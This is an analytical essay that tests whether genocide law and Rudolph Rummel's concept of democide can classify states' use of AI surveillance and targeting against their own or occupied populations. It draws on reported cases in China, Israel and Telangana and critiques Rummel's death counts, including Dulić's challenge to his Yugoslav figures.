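# Democide and mass killing by states as precedents for classifying state misuse of AI surveillance and control

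## AI surveillance and the purposes of classifying state crimes

AI surveillance is the use of software to collect and analyse more data about people than human analysts could process. Governments use it for purposes ranging from fining illegal parkers to choosing whom to arrest. When a state uses the results against part of its own population, or against a population it occupies, the software becomes part of a system of control.

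Genocide and crimes against humanity are categories in international law. Democide is a social science term that the political scientist Rudolph Rummel proposed in *Death By Government* for every kind of murder by government. The people who developed these categories in the twentieth century had shootings, death camps and deliberate famines in mind. Whether the categories also suit states' misuse of AI depends on how the AI systems work and on the purpose of the classification.

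### From collected data to an arrest list

An AI surveillance and control system is software that identifies, scores or selects people from collected data so that a state can act on them. Officials collect data, identify the people it concerns, merge it with other records, score or list those people, and hand the list to police or soldiers.

Data collection needs the least AI. Cameras, phone networks, travel bookings and social media all supply data. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that outside estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China generally run to the hundreds of millions. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, an entry on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes a cloud archive in which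 Unit 8200, a cyber unit of Israeli military intelligence, keeps ordinary Palestinians' phone calls so that officers can play them back.

Face recognition is the best-known way to put names to such data. The software turns a picture of a face into a string of numbers and compares it with the numbers for faces already on file. In November 2026 the Hong Kong police announced that they would add face recognition to the city's CCTV network to track suspects. Each search will need an inspector's approval, and the police will keep data for up to 180 days, according to *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a newsletter on police surveillance. The police also plan to connect cameras in shopping malls, which they say complies with the city's privacy laws. Covering one's face is only a partial defence, because police can also identify people through their phones. Ryan and colleagues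 write that Chinese police tracked down masked protesters against Covid lockdowns in 2022 and warned them at home, though some had never spoken to an officer.

Data-merging platforms join records that different departments hold. Chinese cities call theirs "City Brains". The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste violations, and was connected to at least 290,000 cameras, according to 2021 press reports. A 2023 tender for a town-level platform under the Pudong system called for software that could spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds gather, without specifying which crowds. Hangzhou added the language model DeepSeek-R1 to its City Brain in February 2025, and a county police bureau in Gansu province described a DeepSeek platform that analyses suspects' movements. Such projects no longer need a large staff. In *Governments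 are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Sam Sabin (2026) reported for Axios that one consultant to Mali's national security authorities used Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, to build a system that takes data from the mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people.

For most of the history of surveillance, people had to read or listen to what the state gathered. Language models now do much of that reading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, by Sabin's account, Chinese government users had Claude analyse social media posts, judge how politically sensitive they were and pick possible targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring of a person's movements. A Chinese religious affairs intelligence office replaced many teams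 of analysts with a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Commercial models handle small languages poorly, so the Chinese state pays for its own. A laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean and is working towards a platform to track online opinion and give early warning of trouble. The laboratory's website gives the purpose as "maintaining national stability and ethnic unity".

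The last step is to act on a score with an arrest or a strike. In the West Bank, the Israeli army already uses small language models to search intercepted material for Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers, according to *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian. Commanders choose suspects from lists that keep growing. One intelligence source said that sometimes a division commander "wants 100 arrests per month". Several sources added that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be extended and involves no charge or trial. Unit 8200 was also training a much larger model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations, but the reporters could not establish whether the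 army had used it. The army declined to answer specific questions and said that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure the greatest possible accuracy.

Errors at this step can get people killed. In Gaza, the Israeli army used a program named Lavender to list tens of thousands of suspected militants. +972 Magazine reported that the program had a known error rate of 10 percent, which would mean one wrong name in ten. Human review does not reliably catch such mistakes. Intelligence sources described the checks on Lavender as a "rubber stamp". Ryan and colleagues note that police in Xinjiang had orders to follow a surveillance platform unquestioningly, even though early versions misidentified people.

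The evidence is uneven. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese systems comes from tenders, state media and vendors' advertising, and Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that the company banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a tool to compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" Uyghur-related people travelled. OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had used such a tool. Intelligence services elsewhere disclose even less. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that their AI can likely map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It adds that almost all of this happens in secret, and that British services are exempt from many of the rules that bind other users.

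People who follow these systems differ on how much AI changes state surveillance. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin that AI makes it cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, expects a larger change. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, that people sometimes refuse, and that AI would remove this limit. The two views are compatible, since Klein was describing cases from 2026 and Amodei much more powerful systems, but they have different implications for classification. If AI only increases the amount of surveillance, categories that fit an old-fashioned secret police should still apply. If it lets a handful of officials do what once took thousands of willing subordinates, the usual evidence of a state's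 intent (orders passed down, meetings, witnesses who refused) may become much harder to find.

### Genocide and crimes against humanity

The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined "genocide" in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), from the Greek *genos* (race or tribe) and the Latin *cide* (killing). He used it to mean a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a national group's life, including its culture, language and economy, and counted mass killing as only one of the means.

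The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) turned a narrower version of that idea into law. It lists five acts:

- killing members of the group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately subjecting the group to living conditions calculated to destroy it physically, wholly or partly;
- imposing measures meant to prevent births within the group;
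- forcibly transferring its children to another group.

These acts are genocide only if the person who commits them intends to destroy all or part of a group defined by nationality, ethnicity, race or religion. The Convention adds the words "as such", meaning that the group itself must be the target. Killing a thousand members of a minority to seize their land is mass murder, and it is also genocide only if this intent is proved.

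Four of the five acts that can constitute genocide do not require killing, but courts have largely limited the crime to physical destruction. In *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, William Schabas recounts that the drafters dropped cultural genocide from an early text, keeping only the transfer of children, and voted down a clause on forcing people from their homes. Judges have since cited those votes when declining to treat ethnic cleansing as genocide.

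The Genocide Convention does not protect political groups. This omission matters for AI because software that reads messages can sort people by opinion as easily as by ancestry. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful system could list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so openly. A state that killed everyone on that list would not commit genocide under the Convention unless it also meant to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. To fill this gap, Rummel and the political scientist Barbara Harff independently arrived at the term "politicide" for a government's killing of people because of their politics or for political purposes.

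A crime against humanity is a listed act, such as murder or persecution, that someone commits as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. It requires no intent to destroy a group, and since the 1990s it has covered acts in peacetime as well as in war.

### Four uses of a classification

People classify state crimes to convict, count, predict or condemn, and a category that suits one purpose may work badly for another. To convict, a court needs elements it can test against evidence about a particular defendant. Counting requires a broad definition, simple enough to apply to old records that don't give a motive. Forecasters need signs that appear before the killing starts. Condemnation depends on the public understanding how grave the word is.

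In occupied Yugoslavia, the German army executed civilians at random in reprisal for partisan sabotage. If the purpose was to punish and deter sabotage, a prosecutor would struggle to prove genocide and would do better to charge war crimes. The strict definition of genocide is proper in court, but a historian who used it to count Nazi victims would leave these civilians out. Rummel objected that a count limited to people murdered for their race, religion or other permanent group membership misses millions of the regime's victims. Democide includes the Yugoslav civilians, but no court can convict anyone of it because no treaty makes it a crime.

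Genocide is also a hard category to use for prediction, because proof of intent tends to emerge from documents and trials long afterwards. The International Court of Justice decided Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in February 2007, more than eleven years after the war ended. Schabas notes that the Court held in the same judgment that states must use due diligence to prevent genocide. No government can do that if it waits for a verdict. Surveillance makes this problem worse because a list of names exists before anyone on it has died, so a category that begins with deaths comes too late to serve as a warning.

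No term condemns more strongly than genocide, which lawyers have called "the crime of crimes", but this prestige has drawbacks. In September 2004 the United States invoked the Genocide Convention over Darfur, in western Sudan, and four months later a UN commission of inquiry insisted that crimes against humanity can in some cases be just as serious. Schabas considers the debate over labels often sterile, and he observes that the public uses "genocide" in a sense closer to the legal meaning of crimes against humanity.

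Amodei also wants to condemn, and proposes an international taboo against the worst uses of powerful AI. He argues that large-scale surveillance with such AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity. A prosecutor could not rely on the taboo alone, and would have to show that the surveillance amounted to an act listed as a crime against humanity, most likely persecution, and was part of an attack on civilians.

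### The example state

The following hypothetical case allows the categories to be compared on the same facts. A government uses an AI system to read the messages of 2 million members of a minority. The system flags 300,000 of them, or 15 percent, and the government detains 150,000. Within a year, 900 detainees die from conditions in the camps, and guards shoot another 60.

The 960 deaths amount to 0.64 percent of the detainees and about 0.05 percent of the minority. By death toll alone, the example state's crimes would rank low among the atrocities of the past century. But the death toll does not include the 149,040 detainees who survived the year, or the 1.7 million people whose messages the system read without flagging them. The classification also depends heavily on whether the software searched for signs of faith or of dissent, whether ministers knew that the camps were killing people,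 and why the guards fired, none of which can be determined from the totals.

Responsibility may extend beyond the officials who ran the example state's camps to a company that wrote the flagging software, hosted the messages or kept the system working after the first deaths. The Genocide Convention makes both genocide and complicity in it punishable, whether committed by rulers, officials or private individuals. States can also bring disputes over another state's responsibility to the International Court of Justice. It is therefore necessary to decide both which category fits what the example state did and whether the state, its officials or the company that supplied the technology should answer for it.

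## What democide includes and leaves out

Rummel first used the word "democide" in *Lethal Politics* (1990), a study of killing by the Soviet state, and defined it fully in *Death By Government* (1994). By then, writers were using "genocide" very loosely. The second chapter of *Death By Government*, *Definition of Democide*, lists some of the things they had called genocide: the suppression of Hawaiian culture in American-run schools, rules that let one race adopt another's children, apartheid, the murder of women by men, deaths in Soviet labour camps, and the Holocaust.

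Most of the acts listed in the Genocide Convention need not kill anyone. Yet the Convention leaves out killings that aren't meant to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, as when soldiers beat peasants to death for hiding rice or a government starves prisoners out of revenge. Scholars tried to cover such killings by broadening the definition of genocide. Some added political killings, others added every mass murder by a government, and a few included diseases that European colonists spread by accident. Rummel objected in *Democide in Totalitarian States* that if genocide means all killing by governments, scholars would need a new word for killing people because of the group they belong to.

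Rummel found the other words too narrow. "Politicide" covers the killing of opponents. "Mass murder" covers indiscriminate killing, such as the Japanese army's rampage in Nanking in 1937 and 1938. "Terror" covers the assassination or disappearance of chosen individuals. None of these words covers the killings in which Soviet agencies ordered their subordinates to kill a set number of "enemies of the people" and left them to find the victims. Nor do they cover the deaths of people sent to camps for breaking a petty rule, for sitting on a newspaper with Stalin's picture in it, or because the camp needed workers.

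Rummel modeled democide on the criminal law of murder. He defined it as the intentional killing of an unarmed person by government agents who act in their official role and under government policy or high command. As with a private murder, the victim's race, the provocation and the killer's motive make no difference. Democide also includes deaths that the killers did not want but caused through reckless disregard for life. Harming someone's mind, stealing their child or robbing them of their culture may be terrible, but Rummel left these out because they are not murder.

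### The clauses and the example state

Clauses 1.1 to 1.6 cover government actions designed to cause death. Clauses 2.1 to 2.6 cover deaths that result from a "reckless and depraved disregard for life", which Rummel called practical intentionality and treated as equal to intent. The clauses apply as follows to the example state, with its 900 deaths from camp conditions and 60 shootings.

| Clause | Deaths it covers | In the example state |
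|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Killing people for their religion, race, language, ethnicity, national origin, class, politics, speech or opposition, or for a relationship to such people | Covers the 60 if guards shot them for what they wrote or believed, or for being close to someone the system had flagged |
| 1.2 | Killing to fill a quota, or seizing all of peasants' food | Would apply if police had a number of arrests to reach and the state executed some of those they arrested |
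| 1.3 | Killing to further forced labour or enslavement | Would apply if guards shot detainees who refused to work |
| 1.4 | Massacre, including the killing of captured rebels and prisoners of war | Covers the 60 if guards shot them together, for instance at a protest |
| 1.5 | Lethal living conditions that a government imposes in order to kill | Covers the 900 only if the state meant the camps to kill them |
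| 1.6 | Direct targeting of noncombatants in a war or violent conflict | Does not apply, because the example has no war |
| 2.1 | Deadly conditions in prisons and camps | Covers the 900 if officials knew of the danger and disregarded it |
| 2.2 | Murderous medical experiments | Would apply if doctors tested drugs on detainees who then died |
| 2.3 | Torture or beatings | Would apply to detainees who died under interrogation |
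| 2.4 | Murder, or deadly rape and looting, that a government encourages or condones | Would apply if a mob killed members of the minority while police looked on |
| 2.5 | Famine or epidemic in which officials withhold aid or knowingly make it deadlier | Would apply if an epidemic broke out in the camps and the state refused medicine |
| 2.6 | Forced deportations and expulsions that cause deaths | Would apply to people who died on the way to the camps |

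Although it dates from 1994, clause 1.1 fits AI surveillance well. It lists speech, which the example state's system reads, and relationships, which Rummel's notes say include relatives, colleagues, teachers and students. Software that scores people by whom they telephone will pick out such people. Clause 1.2 is relevant because flagging software has a threshold. If officials set it to yield 300,000 names, they have fixed the number before they know who is on the list, as the Soviet agencies did with their "enemies". The arrests alone would still not be democide.

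The 60 people whom guards shot are victims of democide. They were unarmed detainees, the guards were on duty, and it doesn't matter which of the listed reasons the guards had. Clause h.2 excludes armed civilians in a riot, so a detainee who had died with a weapon in hand would not count. Nor would someone whom a guard killed in a private quarrel, against orders, if the state then prosecuted the guard. This exception would not apply if the state did nothing, because Rummel's *Democratic Peace Q&A* (2005), a collection of his answers to visitors to his website, treats silence and a lack of punishment as evidence that high officials were involved.

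Rummel sets no minimum number of deaths, so one such shooting would be enough. The killing can also be gradual. He used the term "institutionalized democide" for murder that is part of the ordinary working of a political system, and cited North Korea, where a Christian who owns a bible risks execution or a labour camp. The example state's 960 deaths in a year come to about 18 a week. A government that reads everyone's messages every day could keep up that rate for decades without any event that outsiders would call a massacre.

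### Practical intentionality and the camp deaths

The 900 deaths from camp conditions are democide if the government knew that it was endangering the detainees' lives and carried on, even if it wanted them alive. Rummel compares this to a family that imprisons a girl, works her all day, barely feeds her and watches her weaken. Her death is murder even if nobody planned it. He also cites the hundreds of thousands of Soviet political prisoners who died while being transported to labour camps, from heat, cold, hunger and thirst, or at the hands of guards and criminals. Rummel called these deaths democide even though the regime lost workers.

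The state can dispute what it knew. In Rummel's clearest cases, the death toll is enough to show that the government knew. He describes prisons where disease, hunger and overwork leave inmates a life expectancy of three to six months. If the risk of death stays constant, at least 86 percent of inmates in such a prison die within a year, and no government could fail to notice. In the example state, 0.6 percent died. The camps still killed those 900 people, but the toll alone doesn't prove that ministers knew.

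Suppose that 300 of the detainees died in the first four months, before any report reached the ministry, and that 600 died after camp doctors had asked for medicine and heating and the ministry had refused. The 600 later deaths are democide. The first 300 are also democide if it was reckless to lock up 150,000 people before the camps were ready for them. If it was negligent, those deaths resemble manslaughter. Rummel had already spent eight years collecting his data, and he left manslaughter by governments out of it, hoping that others would count it. If the system that flagged the detainees also logs them at roll call each morning, the ministry will struggle to claim that it didn't know about the deaths for four months.

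Rummel's treatment of the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1962 shows how much the count of democide depends on judgments about intent. His chart in *Death By Government* lists the famine among the unintentional causes of mass death, though the government had created it. Harff reports in *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide* (2017) that Rummel later decided the deaths were an intentional result of policy, counted them as democide, and raised his total for the century.

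### The survivors

Neither reading the messages of 2 million people nor detaining the 149,040 who survived the year is democide. Rummel applied the same limit to real cases. Driving people out of a region is not democide unless somebody dies. He considered it genocide but not murder to take Aboriginal children from their families in Australia with the aim of destroying a group. When a reader asked why anyone needed the new term alongside crimes against humanity, he agreed that those cover more, but said his research focused on murder and others were welcome to study the rest.

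When repression is so bad that people risk likely death to escape it, *Democratic Peace Q&A* also counts those who die in the attempt, such as the boat people who died fleeing Vietnam from the late 1970s. If members of the example state's minority froze to death on a mountain pass while fleeing the camps, they would be victims of democide even though no official had killed them directly.

### Rebels, contractors and helpers

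Rummel defines a government by its control of a territory and the people in it. Under clause 3a, this includes a ruling party, such as the Chinese Communist Party, and a rebel or warlord army in a region it has conquered. Harff, who had also found "government" too narrow a term for the killers in Sudan and eastern Congo, uses "contending authorities". Rummel also counted deaths in the Congo Free State, which was King Leopold II's private possession, not a Belgian colony. Killings by groups that control no territory are not democide. Rummel classed the attacks of 11 September 2001 as mass murder and a hate crime if al-Qaeda carried them out largely on its own.

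A government must control territory under this definition, so a militia that seized the minority's region and ran the camps would itself commit democide, while a cloud company that stored every message the minority had ever sent would not count as a government.

Clause 3b counts the actions of private killers as the government's if the government approves, aids or accepts them. Rummel had in mind brigands, press-gangs and death squads such as those in Guatemala and El Salvador. If the example state hired a security firm whose guards shot the 60 detainees, the killings would still count as the state's.

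This rule attributes private killings to a government, but no rule makes a private helper answerable for what a government does. The company that wrote the flagging software killed nobody and did not choose who would die, so the classification leaves it out, however much it knew about the camps. Rummel faced the same problem with governments that help other governments. A reader asked whether American support for the regimes in Guatemala and Indonesia made their killings American democide. Rummel said no, because the United States had not directed them. He suggested that deliberately ignoring such killings could be called "second order democide", but he declined to count it. Otherwise Finland, which fought beside Germany against the Soviet Union, would have to answer for millions of Nazi murders there, and the same deaths would be counted under two governments.

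This is a good reason for someone compiling statistics. Rummel did blame helpers, and in *Democide in Totalitarian States* he called the covert American support for Indonesia's generals during the killings that began in 1965 "particularly reprehensible". But he had no category for such help comparable to aiding and abetting in criminal law.

### An execution on a software-generated charge

Suppose the example state's system identifies a detainee as a foreign spy, a court convicts him and the state executes him. Clause h.1 excludes executions for crimes that most of the world treats as capital, such as murder, rape, spying and treason, unless there is evidence that the government invented the charge to execute the accused. If the charge came from a software error, no official invented it, so the execution would not count as democide under a literal reading of h.1.

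Rummel also counts all summary executions and all executions after mock trials as democide, and he excludes capital punishment only when it follows a fair and public trial. A trial isn't fair if the judge convicts on a software score that the defence can't examine, so the resulting execution is democide. If the court heard independent evidence, let the defence challenge the score and still reached the wrong verdict, the execution is a miscarriage of justice and falls outside the definition. An execution for a trivial offence is democide even if the software is accurate. Rummel counts the execution of a worker for telling an anti-government joke, and a system that correctly finds such jokes among 2 million people's messages would make these executions easier to carry out.

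Good faith is harder to judge when officials know a system's error rate. A reader asked Rummel about a missile that a CIA drone fired at "a tall man wearing Arab clothes". Rummel replied that if the operators simply meant to kill such a man, it was murder. If they meant to kill a leader of al-Qaeda or the Taliban but showed wanton disregard for the chance that he was a civilian, it was also democide. If they had assessed the situation carefully and had substantial reason to think he was such a leader, it was a legal act of war. This last case fits clause h.3, which excludes noncombatants who die in attacks on military targets. The same distinctions can be applied to a court that relies on software, or to an army that uses it to choose targets. Officials who know how often the system errs and check nothing show wanton disregard, so their killings are democide.

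### A death in custody after a false match

In January 2023 police in the Indian state of Telangana picked up Khadeer Khan, a day labourer, because he resembled a man whom a security camera had filmed snatching a chain. They held him for five days before releasing him. He said in a video that they had tortured him, and he died in hospital in Hyderabad. The News Minute's *Telangana custodial death victim was wrongly picked up through 'CCTV identification'* could not establish whether police had used face recognition, although every police station in Hyderabad has an app for it. A sub-inspector said that officers consider a match above 70 percent good but also look at other factors. Khan's wife said police had told her that the thief had a handkerchief over his face and that the hair on the back of his head looked like her husband's.

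If the allegation is true, Khan's death falls under clause 2.3, which covers torture or beatings. The false match explains why he was in the cell, but it doesn't affect the classification, because torturing the real thief to death would also have been democide.

The classification then depends on whether the government accepted what its officers did. A deputy superintendent told The News Minute that police had followed procedure throughout. But Telangana Today's *Death after custodial torture* (2023) reports that the state's police chief ordered an inquiry and removed an inspector, a sub-inspector and two constables from their station. The state's High Court also took up the case on its own initiative. Under Rummel's test these steps count against government acceptance, which would make the killing an ordinary murder by policemen. It would look more like democide if the inquiry led to no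 punishment, or if such deaths were common and the state tolerated them.

### A relief list drawn up by algorithm

Clause 2.5 covers famines in which officials withhold aid. Software already helps decide who gets food in Telangana, where a system named Samagra Vedika combines up to 30 official databases into a profile of each resident and rejects claimants who appear, for example, to own a car. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes how the system confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and officials refused the family subsidised rice. When Ali's widow, Bismillah Bee, traced the car to its real owner, officials admitted the error but still turned her down, saying her family's income was too high, although it was below the limit.

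In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck the food cards it had cancelled. By July officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, which suggests that at least 7.5 percent of those cancellations had been wrong. The government had put its error rate below 5 percent and said it had corrected most mistakes. A senior official said the old system of personal visits had led to corruption. But *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in Telangana* (Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi 2024) reports that the government knew of the errors and did not fix them.

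That would be strong evidence of knowing disregard. Democide also requires a death caused by the loss of food, and families may find that link hard to prove. Vaid (2021), in *The link between India's biometric ID scheme and starvation*, describes the case of Koili Devi in Jharkhand, whose 11-year-old daughter died in 2017 after the authorities cancelled the family's ration card because nobody had linked it to the national biometric identity scheme. Devi says the girl starved, and local authorities say she died of malaria. There was no famine in Jharkhand or Telangana, but such deaths may still fall within the definition, because clauses 2.1 to 2.6 are examples of reckless disregard, not a closed list.

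If the example state's software removed 400,000 people from the relief list during a famine and 7.5 percent of the removals were mistakes, 30,000 hungry people would lose their food in error. Deaths that occurred before anyone had checked the list might be mere negligence. If ministers saw an audit reporting that error rate and kept the list unchanged, the deaths that followed would be democide. If they had told the programmers to exclude detainees' families from the list, the exclusion would be deliberate, and starving people for their relationship to others falls under clause 1.1.

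A relief agency does not commit democide merely because it lacks the resources to help everyone. The World Food Programme cannot reach all 6 million hungry people in Somalia, and it uses AI tools to place supplies where conditions are about to worsen, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026). Some of the people it misses may die, but the agency doesn't govern them and isn't withholding food it could deliver.

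### The case for a wide definition, and its price

Each narrower category would cover only some of the example state's 960 dead. The deaths would be genocide only if the state meant to destroy the minority or part of it. Politicide fits detainees whom the state killed for their politics, which is plausible if the software searched for dissent and less so if it searched for signs of prayer. Mass murder, in Rummel's sense, covers people killed by guards who fired into a crowd. The categories also overlap. Rummel regarded the Soviet deportation and murder of ethnic Germans as both genocide and politicide. His chart puts Hitler's 1934 purge of the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force, under politicide, and Stalin's purge of communists two years later under terror. Since democide includes all of these, an analyst can count the dead before deciding which subtype applies.

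Harff considers the definition of democide clear, which she thinks is necessary for explaining anything, and sees advantages in its breadth. Some scholars concluded that the killings of Cambodians under Pol Pot could not be genocide because killers and victims belonged to the same ethnic group, and others coined "auto-genocide" to get around this. The problem doesn't arise with democide, because the victims need not belong to any group. For the same reason, nobody has to work out how many deaths would destroy a group "in part".

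Intent is also easier to prove. Harff reads Rummel as inferring intent from outcomes, so an action that inevitably leads to death is probably democide. She similarly infers genocidal intent when killers repeatedly target a group's members in a sustained campaign. Inferring intent this way helps when a state leaves much of its target selection to software, because an investigator does not need a written order or an official's confession of hatred for the minority. It helps less with the example state's camps, where more than 99 percent of detainees survived the year. Death there was far from inevitable, so the investigator still needs evidence of what ministers knew.

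Harff's main complaint is that democide is so broad that it combines kinds of violence researchers should study separately. She thinks Rummel's data would have been more useful if he had concentrated on narrower types, such as genocide and politicide, ethnic war or state terrorism, whose causes other scholars have compared. When a reader made a similar point, Rummel answered that the subcategories were still available to anyone who wanted them.

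They do not fully solve the problem, because a death count can hide what a government has done to a group. Harff mentions the 30,000 Muslim Brothers and other civilians whom the Syrian government killed in 1981 and 1982, a number that hardly shows in Rummel's data. Genocide has no minimum death toll. Wiping out a group's leaders can endanger its survival, and she thinks the victims could in principle number a few hundred. If the 60 people whom the example state's guards shot were the minority's leading clergy and teachers, a democide count would record 60 deaths and nothing about how their loss affected the rest of the minority.

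## Rummel's death counts and whether state power leads to killing

Rummel counted the victims of democide to find out which governments commit it. His best-known total is about 169 million people killed between 1900 and 1987, and he concluded that the more power a government has, the more people it kills. Other scholars have challenged the total and the conclusion. If he was right, AI surveillance is dangerous whatever its purpose, because it increases a government's power over the people it watches.

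### How Rummel reached 169 million

Governments seldom keep honest records of the people they murder, so Rummel worked from other people's estimates. As he explained in his 1994 article *Power Kills*, he recorded almost 8,200 estimates of killings, wars and related events from more than a thousand sources. He then divided each regime's killing into parts, such as camps, massacres and deportations, and added up the lowest estimates for each part to get a low total and the highest to get a high total.

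Rummel reasoned that the true toll would almost always lie between the sum of all the lowest estimates and the sum of all the highest. He therefore used even sources he considered propaganda, such as official Iraqi figures for Kurdish deaths, because a biased source could help him find one end of the range. But he discarded absurd claims, including a Khmer Rouge leader's statement that only 30,000 Cambodians had died under the regime.

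Rummel used his judgment to choose a "most probable" figure within each range, rather than averaging the two ends. For the Soviet Union, his range was 28 million to 127 million and his most probable figure was 62 million, according to *Rudy Rummel* (Gleditsch, 2017), an assessment by a peace researcher who once worked for him. He settled on a number below the midpoint of 77.5 million after weighing the quality of the sources and the views of specialists. For Communist China, he chose 35 million from a range of 6 million to 103 million.

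The world total is the sum of these middle figures. Four regimes account for about three quarters of it: the Soviet Union with 62 million, Communist China with 35 million, Nazi Germany with 21 million and Nationalist China with 10 million. Adding the highest estimates instead gives almost 360 million deaths.

Rummel often printed his results to the nearest thousand, which makes them look far more exact than they are. The extra digits come from adding up many rough numbers. He wrote that he would be amazed if later archival research came within 10 percent of his figure for Cambodia, and he pointed out that the best estimates of Jewish deaths in the Holocaust still differed by 41 percent after decades of work on captured German files.

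### The rise to 262 million

Rummel later raised his total for the whole century up to 1999 from 174 million deaths to 262 million because he changed his mind about two events. According to a note on his website, also headed *20th Century Democide*, he added 38 million for the Chinese famine and 50 million for European colonies.

Rummel had previously left the famine out of his total. In a message published by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2005), he explained that he now considered it intentional because he believed that Mao Zedong had known about the starvation from the beginning and did not care. For the new total, he used the 38 million deaths given in Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography of Mao instead of his own estimate of 27 million, because he trusted their sources.

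Rummel's count of colonial killings changed even more. In 2001 he searched his tables for killings by eight European powers in Africa and Asia after 1900 and found only 870,000. He told other genocide scholars that he had missed enormous crimes, and that France may have killed several million people in its part of the Congo by copying King Leopold's system of forced labour. The 50 million he eventually added is a rough estimate for many poorly documented places.

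These two decisions raised the total by half. A reader who accepts Rummel's definition of democide but thinks Mao was criminally negligent rather than reckless can subtract 38 million deaths.

### Dulić's test on Yugoslavia

Josip Broz Tito's Communist Partisans won control of Yugoslavia during the Second World War and killed many prisoners, rivals and alleged collaborators. In *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide*, Rummel estimated that Tito's government killed between 585,000 and 2,130,000 people, with a middle estimate of 1,072,000.

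Many of the steps towards this figure were guesses. Estimates of Croats killed, for example, overlapped with estimates of "collaborators" killed, and Rummel did not know by how much. He added 25 percent of the low figure, 50 percent of the middle one and 75 percent of the high one, assuming that the rest had already been counted. He found only two estimates of deaths in Tito's prisons and labour camps, so he assumed that between 1 and 5 percent of inmates died each year until 1955, and that the rate was half as high for the next ten years. This gave him between 17,000 and 206,000 deaths.

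Rummel also kept claims that he doubted. One author wrote, without giving a basis, that the Chetniks, a Serbian royalist force, had killed 500,000 Croats. Rummel could find no other figure that came close, but he used this one as his high estimate and set his middle estimate at a fifth of it, or 100,000 deaths.

In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, the historian Tomislav Dulić (2004) used Rummel's chapter on Yugoslavia as a test case. He argued that Rummel's sources were largely hearsay and unscholarly claims, often by highly biased authors. He also found Rummel's middle estimates much too high when he compared them with the work of Yugoslav demographers.

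In 1946 Tito's government put Yugoslavia's war deaths at 1,706,000. The statistician Bogoljub Kočović reduced this to 1,014,000 in 1985, and the demographer Vladimir Žerjavić estimated 1,027,000 four years later. Both men counted soldiers and civilians. Rummel's range for democide alone, by all sides and during the war only, starts at 1,230,000. If Kočović and Žerjavić are even roughly right, Rummel's lowest estimate of the murdered exceeds total war deaths, so the true democide figure lies below his range.

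Rummel had tried to check his result by projecting Yugoslavia's 1965 population at its earlier growth rate and subtracting the actual population. He found that his death toll fit within the gap. But the gap also includes children who were never born and people who left the country, so a toll that is far too high could still fit within it. Dulić concluded that Rummel's middle figures in fact conflict with his own data on the missing population.

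Dulić also rejected an assumption on which the whole method rests, that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. They cannot do so when the estimates are very far apart, because an underestimate can be off by no more than the true death toll. If a government killed 100,000 people, an estimate of zero is too low by 100,000, while a propagandist's estimate of a million is too high by 900,000.

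Gleditsch reports that Rummel dismissed the criticism and said that anyone who attacked his numbers had a responsibility to produce better ones. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) wrote that Rummel had avoided the main point, which was how to judge sources. Dulić said it was still undecided whether a corrected method would change Rummel's results significantly.

Dulić made the stronger case, because a critic can show that a number rests on rumour without knowing the true number. Victims of Communism, an anti-communist foundation with no reason to play the killings down, reports in *Uncovering Tito's Hidden Crimes* that historians put the number of civilians and prisoners killed without trial in 1944 and 1945 at 150,000 or more. Rummel attributed a much larger number, 500,000 deaths, to Tito's government between July 1944 and the end of the war.

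Yugoslavia makes up only 0.6 percent of Rummel's 169 million, so his errors there matter little unless he made similar ones elsewhere. The Soviet figure matters most, and it looks badly inflated. Rummel attributed almost 40 million deaths to the Soviet camp system over 70 years. He published his Soviet study in 1990, just before historians gained access to the camp administration's files, which record roughly 1.6 million deaths under Stalin. The files are incomplete, partly because camps released prisoners who were about to die, but few historians believe that they omit tens of millions. Gleditsch mentions a reviewer who complained that Rummel had used no Russian-language sources and had treated all secondary works as equally good.

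Other figures of Rummel's have held up better. Harff once wrote that he almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses, but in 2017 she judged his figures for Cambodia consistent with other scholars' estimates, given his wide definition. She had lowered her own Cambodian estimate to between 1.2 and 1.3 million after reading a CIA demographic study, whereas Rummel's figure for the Khmer Rouge was about 2 million. She also thinks it reasonable to start from high figures, since killers rarely report their victims.

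### The claim that power kills

In *20th Century Democide*, the opening chapter of *Death By Government*, Rummel summed up his findings as "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." He meant that governments murder more people the more arbitrarily they can act, and that elections, courts, the press and rival institutions reduce the killing by restraining them.

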